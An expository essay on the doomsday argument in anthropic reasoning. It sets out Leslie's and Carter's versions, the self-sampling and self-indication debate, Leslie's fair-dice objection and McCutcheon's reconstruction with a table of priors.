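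Odds of 53 to 1 are a probability of about 98%.

The calculation doesn't use the number 60 billion. Any rank up to 200 billion would give the same answer, so the formula doesn't quite favour totals that make a person's rank typical. Greenberg (1999), reviewing Leslie's book in the *London Review of Books*, illustrates this with a hat that contains either 20 or 40 names. If yours is the 20th drawn, the odds shift towards 20 names, even though 20th is in the middle of 40 and at the end of 20. In the same way, a rank of 60 billionth supports a total of 61 billion almost twice as strongly as a total of 120 billion, which would put the person exactly halfway. Leslie's distinction between ordinary and extraordinary positions is a good guide when the two totals are very far apart, but the calculation depends on every rank within a given total being equally likely.

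### A shift, with no date attached

In his 1994 article *Anthropic Prediction*, Leslie illustrates the argument with names drawn from a hat. He starts with a 2% probability that a hat containing his name holds ten names and a 98% probability that it holds a thousand. If his name is among the first three drawn, the probability of ten names rises to about 67%. He then has reason to suspect that few names are left, even though some names had to come out early however many there were, just as some humans had to be born early. He next supposes that a human has a 10% chance of living in the 1990s if humanity ends by 2100, and a 0.1% chance if it lasts many more centuries. Finding himself alive in the 1990s then raises an initial 1% probability of the early end to slightly more than 50%.

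These results depend on the starting probabilities. Someone who initially gave the smaller total in Bostrom's example only one chance in a million would end up giving it about one in a thousand, and could still expect a long future. Leslie thought that Nielsen, who discusses the subject over six pages of his 1989 paper, may have missed this. The criticism fits the paper's abstract, where Nielsen makes his forecast without mentioning a starting probability.

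Leslie raised his own estimate of the risk of extinction by less than the worked examples might suggest. In his 1996 newspaper article, he says he was at first inclined to put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5%, a "guesstimate" based on dangers such as nuclear war, engineered diseases and runaway warming. After considering the doomsday argument, he raised it to 40%. This increased the odds of extinction from 1:19 to 2:3, a factor of about 13, compared with a factor of 1,000 in Bostrom's example.

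Kopf and colleagues work out which priors would let the argument make a large difference. They consider priors proportional to $1/N^s$, up to some enormous maximum. If s is greater than 2, the expected total is already close to the number of people born so far, so the argument changes little. If s is less than 1, the expected total remains far above that number even after the prior is divided by N. The argument turns an expectation of a very long future into an expectation of a short one only when s is between 1 and 2.

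### Who assumed what

The equal chances in the formula are now usually justified by Bostrom's Self-Sampling Assumption. Olum (2000) explains in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* that, under this assumption, each of us should reason like "a random sample drawn from the set of all observers". Neither Carter in his lecture nor Leslie in his early papers stated that rule. Leslie relied on a preference for typical positions, and Bostrom offers self-sampling as a more precise version of it. Carter started by correcting likelihoods for selection effects, and made his assumption of equal chances explicit only later.

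Carter accepted Leslie's version. According to Leslie, Carter wrote to him that its Bayesianism correctly represented Carter's own reasoning. The letter supports the use of prior probabilities, but does not show that Carter held a general rule about all observers.

In the same article, Leslie says that Carter investigated the theme in a 1983 lecture but left it out of the printed version, apart from the hint in the discussion. If so, the argument was already in the Royal Society lecture. Leslie's account fits badly with Carter's answer to McCrea, which treated man-made disaster as a separate matter. But Leslie was corresponding with Carter by then, so his statement deserves some weight.

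Stating the rule precisely also requires deciding who counts as an observer, which is difficult. Olum imagines that God tosses a coin and creates ten humans if it lands heads, or ten humans and 990 chimpanzees if it lands tails. You know that you are one of the humans. If you count chimpanzees among the observers you might have been, self-sampling makes heads 99% likely, and if you don't, the probability stays at 50%. Leslie faces a similar problem in deciding who belongs to the human race, because he expected any descendants living millions of years from now to have evolved into a much modified form.

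Greenberg objects, more basically, that nobody picked us at random from all the humans who will ever live. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, reply that self-sampling doesn't require an actual random draw. A contestant facing three closed doors can give each a one-in-three chance of hiding the prize without believing that anyone placed it randomly. That seems right but incomplete, because the contestant doesn't know where the prize is, while anyone considering the doomsday argument has always known roughly when they were born. The equal chances therefore have to describe what a person would have believed without that knowledge.

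### More people, more chances to be one of them

In 1992, in the same issue of the *Philosophical Quarterly* as Leslie's *Doomsday Revisited*, the Dutch physicist and philosopher Dennis Dieks raised the problem of what a person would have believed about the total number of humans before learning their own birth rank. If humanity lasts for a very long time, there are far more people for anyone to be, so finding that one exists as a human should itself favour a long future. Bostrom later called this principle the Self-Indication Assumption.

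Kopf and colleagues arrived at the same objection in 1994 and set out the mathematics. (They also cite a private communication from Leslie that credits Tipler with naming the argument, which is better evidence for that than Leslie's vague phrase of 1996.) They write $P_0(N)$ for the probability that a human history contains N people, with no requirement that a particular observer be one of them. If the observer has an equal chance of being anyone in any equally probable history, the probability that the observer's own history contains N people is

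$$P(N)\propto N\,P_0(N)$$

Learning the birth rank then divides this by N:

$$P(N\mid r)\propto \frac{1}{N}\times N\,P_0(N)=P_0(N)\quad\text{for } N\ge r$$

The effect of existing at all and the effect of having a particular birth rank cancel, so a birth rank only rules out totals smaller than itself. In Bostrom's example, existing at all would lower the odds of the smaller total from 1:19 to 1:19,000, and a birth rank of 60 billion would raise them back to 1:19, a probability of 5%.

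Kopf and colleagues compare this to choosing a house. Suppose one road has 10 houses and another has 1,000. A house picked at random from all 1,010 is 99% likely to be on the long road. But if it turns out to be the seventh house from the north end, it is equally likely to be on either road, because each has one seventh house.

The ordinary urn analogy assumes that ball 3 is certain to be in the urn. One of Greenberg's urns drops that assumption. It contains either 10 or 100 balls, but if there are only 10, they could be any 10 of the numbers from 1 to 100. Ball 3 then has a one in ten chance of being in the urn, and a one in ten chance of being drawn if it is there. Its overall chance of being drawn is one in a hundred, the same as with 100 balls, so drawing it gives no evidence of how many balls there are. The doomsday argument makes an assumption similar to the ordinary analogy's, that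 you would have existed even if human history were short.

Leslie had already considered and rejected this objection. In a passage of his 1992 article in *Mind*, quoted by Kopf and colleagues, he says it is wrong to treat ourselves as if we had once been "immaterial souls harbouring hopes of becoming embodied". Holding a ticket in a real lottery can be evidence that the organisers gave out many, because the people without tickets exist too, but there was no crowd of unborn people waiting for bodies.

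Leslie also thought that Dieks had made birth rank implausibly uninformative. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* quotes him comparing this to arguing that being bitten by a dog is no evidence that the dog habitually bites. But the comparison leaves out part of Dieks's point. A dog's habits don't affect how many people exist to be bitten, so no factor of N cancels the evidence from the bite.

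Olum describes two experiments that clarify the disagreement. In both, an experimenter tosses a fair coin and fills ten numbered rooms if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. In the first, she draws all the subjects at random from a very large pool. If you are chosen, tails is 99% likely, and finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms brings the probability back to 50%. In the second, she has guaranteed you a place whichever way the coin lands. Being in a room is then no evidence about the coin, and learning that your room number is ten or less makes heads 99% likely.

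Leslie's conclusion requires a person to assume that they would have existed under either hypothesis. Olum objects that at most ten people could have been guaranteed to exist if the coin might land heads, so most of a thousand subjects could not assume this. Dieks's conclusion requires treating people who might have existed in the same way as people who do exist, even though the actual people were not drawn from a pool of possible ones.

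That assumption also leads to what Bostrom calls the problem of the presumptuous philosopher. If one theory of physics predicts a trillion times as many observers as another, self-indication favours it by a factor of a trillion before anyone does an experiment. According to *What, Precisely, is Carter's Doomsday Argument?*, Olum accepts this but suggests that a theory might deserve a lower prior probability in proportion to the size of the universe it predicts.

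Kopf and colleagues thought the doomsday argument was unnecessary for anyone who starts from the more basic $P_0(N)$, but they did not think they had disproved it. Carter, Leslie and Gott sent them long replies and continued to disagree. Dieks (2007), in *Reasoning about the future*, later made his own case using ordinary forecasts. He argued that scientific estimates of future risks already reflect our place in history, because we use them on the understanding that we live now. On this view, the 5% in Bostrom's example should not change, because it already accounts for birth rank.

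### Fair dice and loaded dice

Leslie conceded that chance could be a problem for the argument. If the world is radically indeterministic, there may be no fact yet about how many humans will ever live, whereas a hat holds a definite number of names even if nobody has counted them. He replied in *Anthropic Prediction* that the world might be deterministic, and that even if it isn't, chance events might have little influence on whether humanity survives something like a pollution crisis. He added that the argument still counts against anyone who calls a long future highly probable, since that claim already implies that chance is unlikely to prevent it.

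Leslie went further in his 1996 book, and *What, Precisely, is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* quotes his thought experiment. You are in a room with as many people as will have been born by 2150. God throws two indeterministic dice, and unless they land double six, he fills a second room with 90,000 times as many people. Leslie says that if you know the dice are fair, finding yourself in the first room gives you no reason to think they landed double six, and the probability is still 1 in 36. The standard urn calculation would instead give odds of more than 2,500 to 1 in favour of double six.

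He thought this weakened the doomsday argument without destroying it, because nobody knows the true chance that humanity will survive. If you suspect the dice are loaded, being in the small room can strengthen your suspicion that they favour double six.

Olum suspects the difficulty comes from the order of events. If the coin in his experiment is indeterministic, the experimenter has to fill the first ten rooms before anyone can know how it will land, so she cannot give you an equal chance of being put in each of the thousand rooms if they turn out to be needed. People also fill the early places in human history before the late ones.

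Leslie kept to the weaker version. The summary of *Risking human extinction* (Leslie 1999) says that the world is probably indeterministic and that people may well have a good chance of surviving the next five centuries. In *Infinitely long afterlives and the doomsday argument* (Leslie 2008), he allowed that such reasoning may not support a strongly pessimistic conclusion in a non-deterministic world.

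### McCutcheon's reconstruction

In *What, Precisely, is Carter's Doomsday Argument?*, McCutcheon argues that the uncertainty about the dice matters more than the indeterminism. In Carter's 1983 paper, the rival hypotheses were general theories, for instance about whether life is common on habitable planets. McCutcheon therefore applies Carter's method to theories about how often species like ours end early.

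Let x be the fraction of such species that end after 200 billion members, while the rest reach 200 trillion. Every species has 200 billion members with ranks up to 200 billion. Among all members of all the species, the fraction with ranks that low is

$$\frac{1}{x+1000(1-x)}=\frac{1}{1000-999x}$$

The likelihood of a low birth rank is about 1/500 if half of all species end early, about 1/11 if 99% do, and 1 if they all do. A low rank therefore favours theories on which nearly every species ends early, and the strength of the conclusion depends on the prior probability of such theories.

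McCutcheon tries four common probability distributions for x. Each has an average of one half, so the probability of an early end for humanity starts at 50%. The table also includes the two extreme cases.

| Prior belief about x | Probability of an early end, given a low rank |
|---|---|
| Certainly one half | 50% |
| Probably near one half | 66% |
| Any value equally likely | 86% |
| Concentrated towards 0 and 1, with almost nothing near one half | 95% |
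| Concentrated more sharply at 0 and 1 | 97% |
| Either exactly 0 or exactly 1 | 99.9% |

When x is known to be one half, the chance of an early end is also known, as with Leslie's fair dice, and a low rank does not change it. The urn version corresponds to the last row, where either every species ends early or none does. McCutcheon thinks Carter would choose a prior concentrated near the extremes, because in 1983 Carter treated evolution's typical timescale as probably either much shorter or much longer than the life of a star. That is weak evidence for what Carter would assume about extinction, and McCutcheon calls it anecdotal.

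The reconstruction explains well why Leslie distinguished fair dice from loaded ones. It is less reliable as history, because Carter told Leslie that his version was correct, and the calculation Carter recalled in 2022 was about only our own species.
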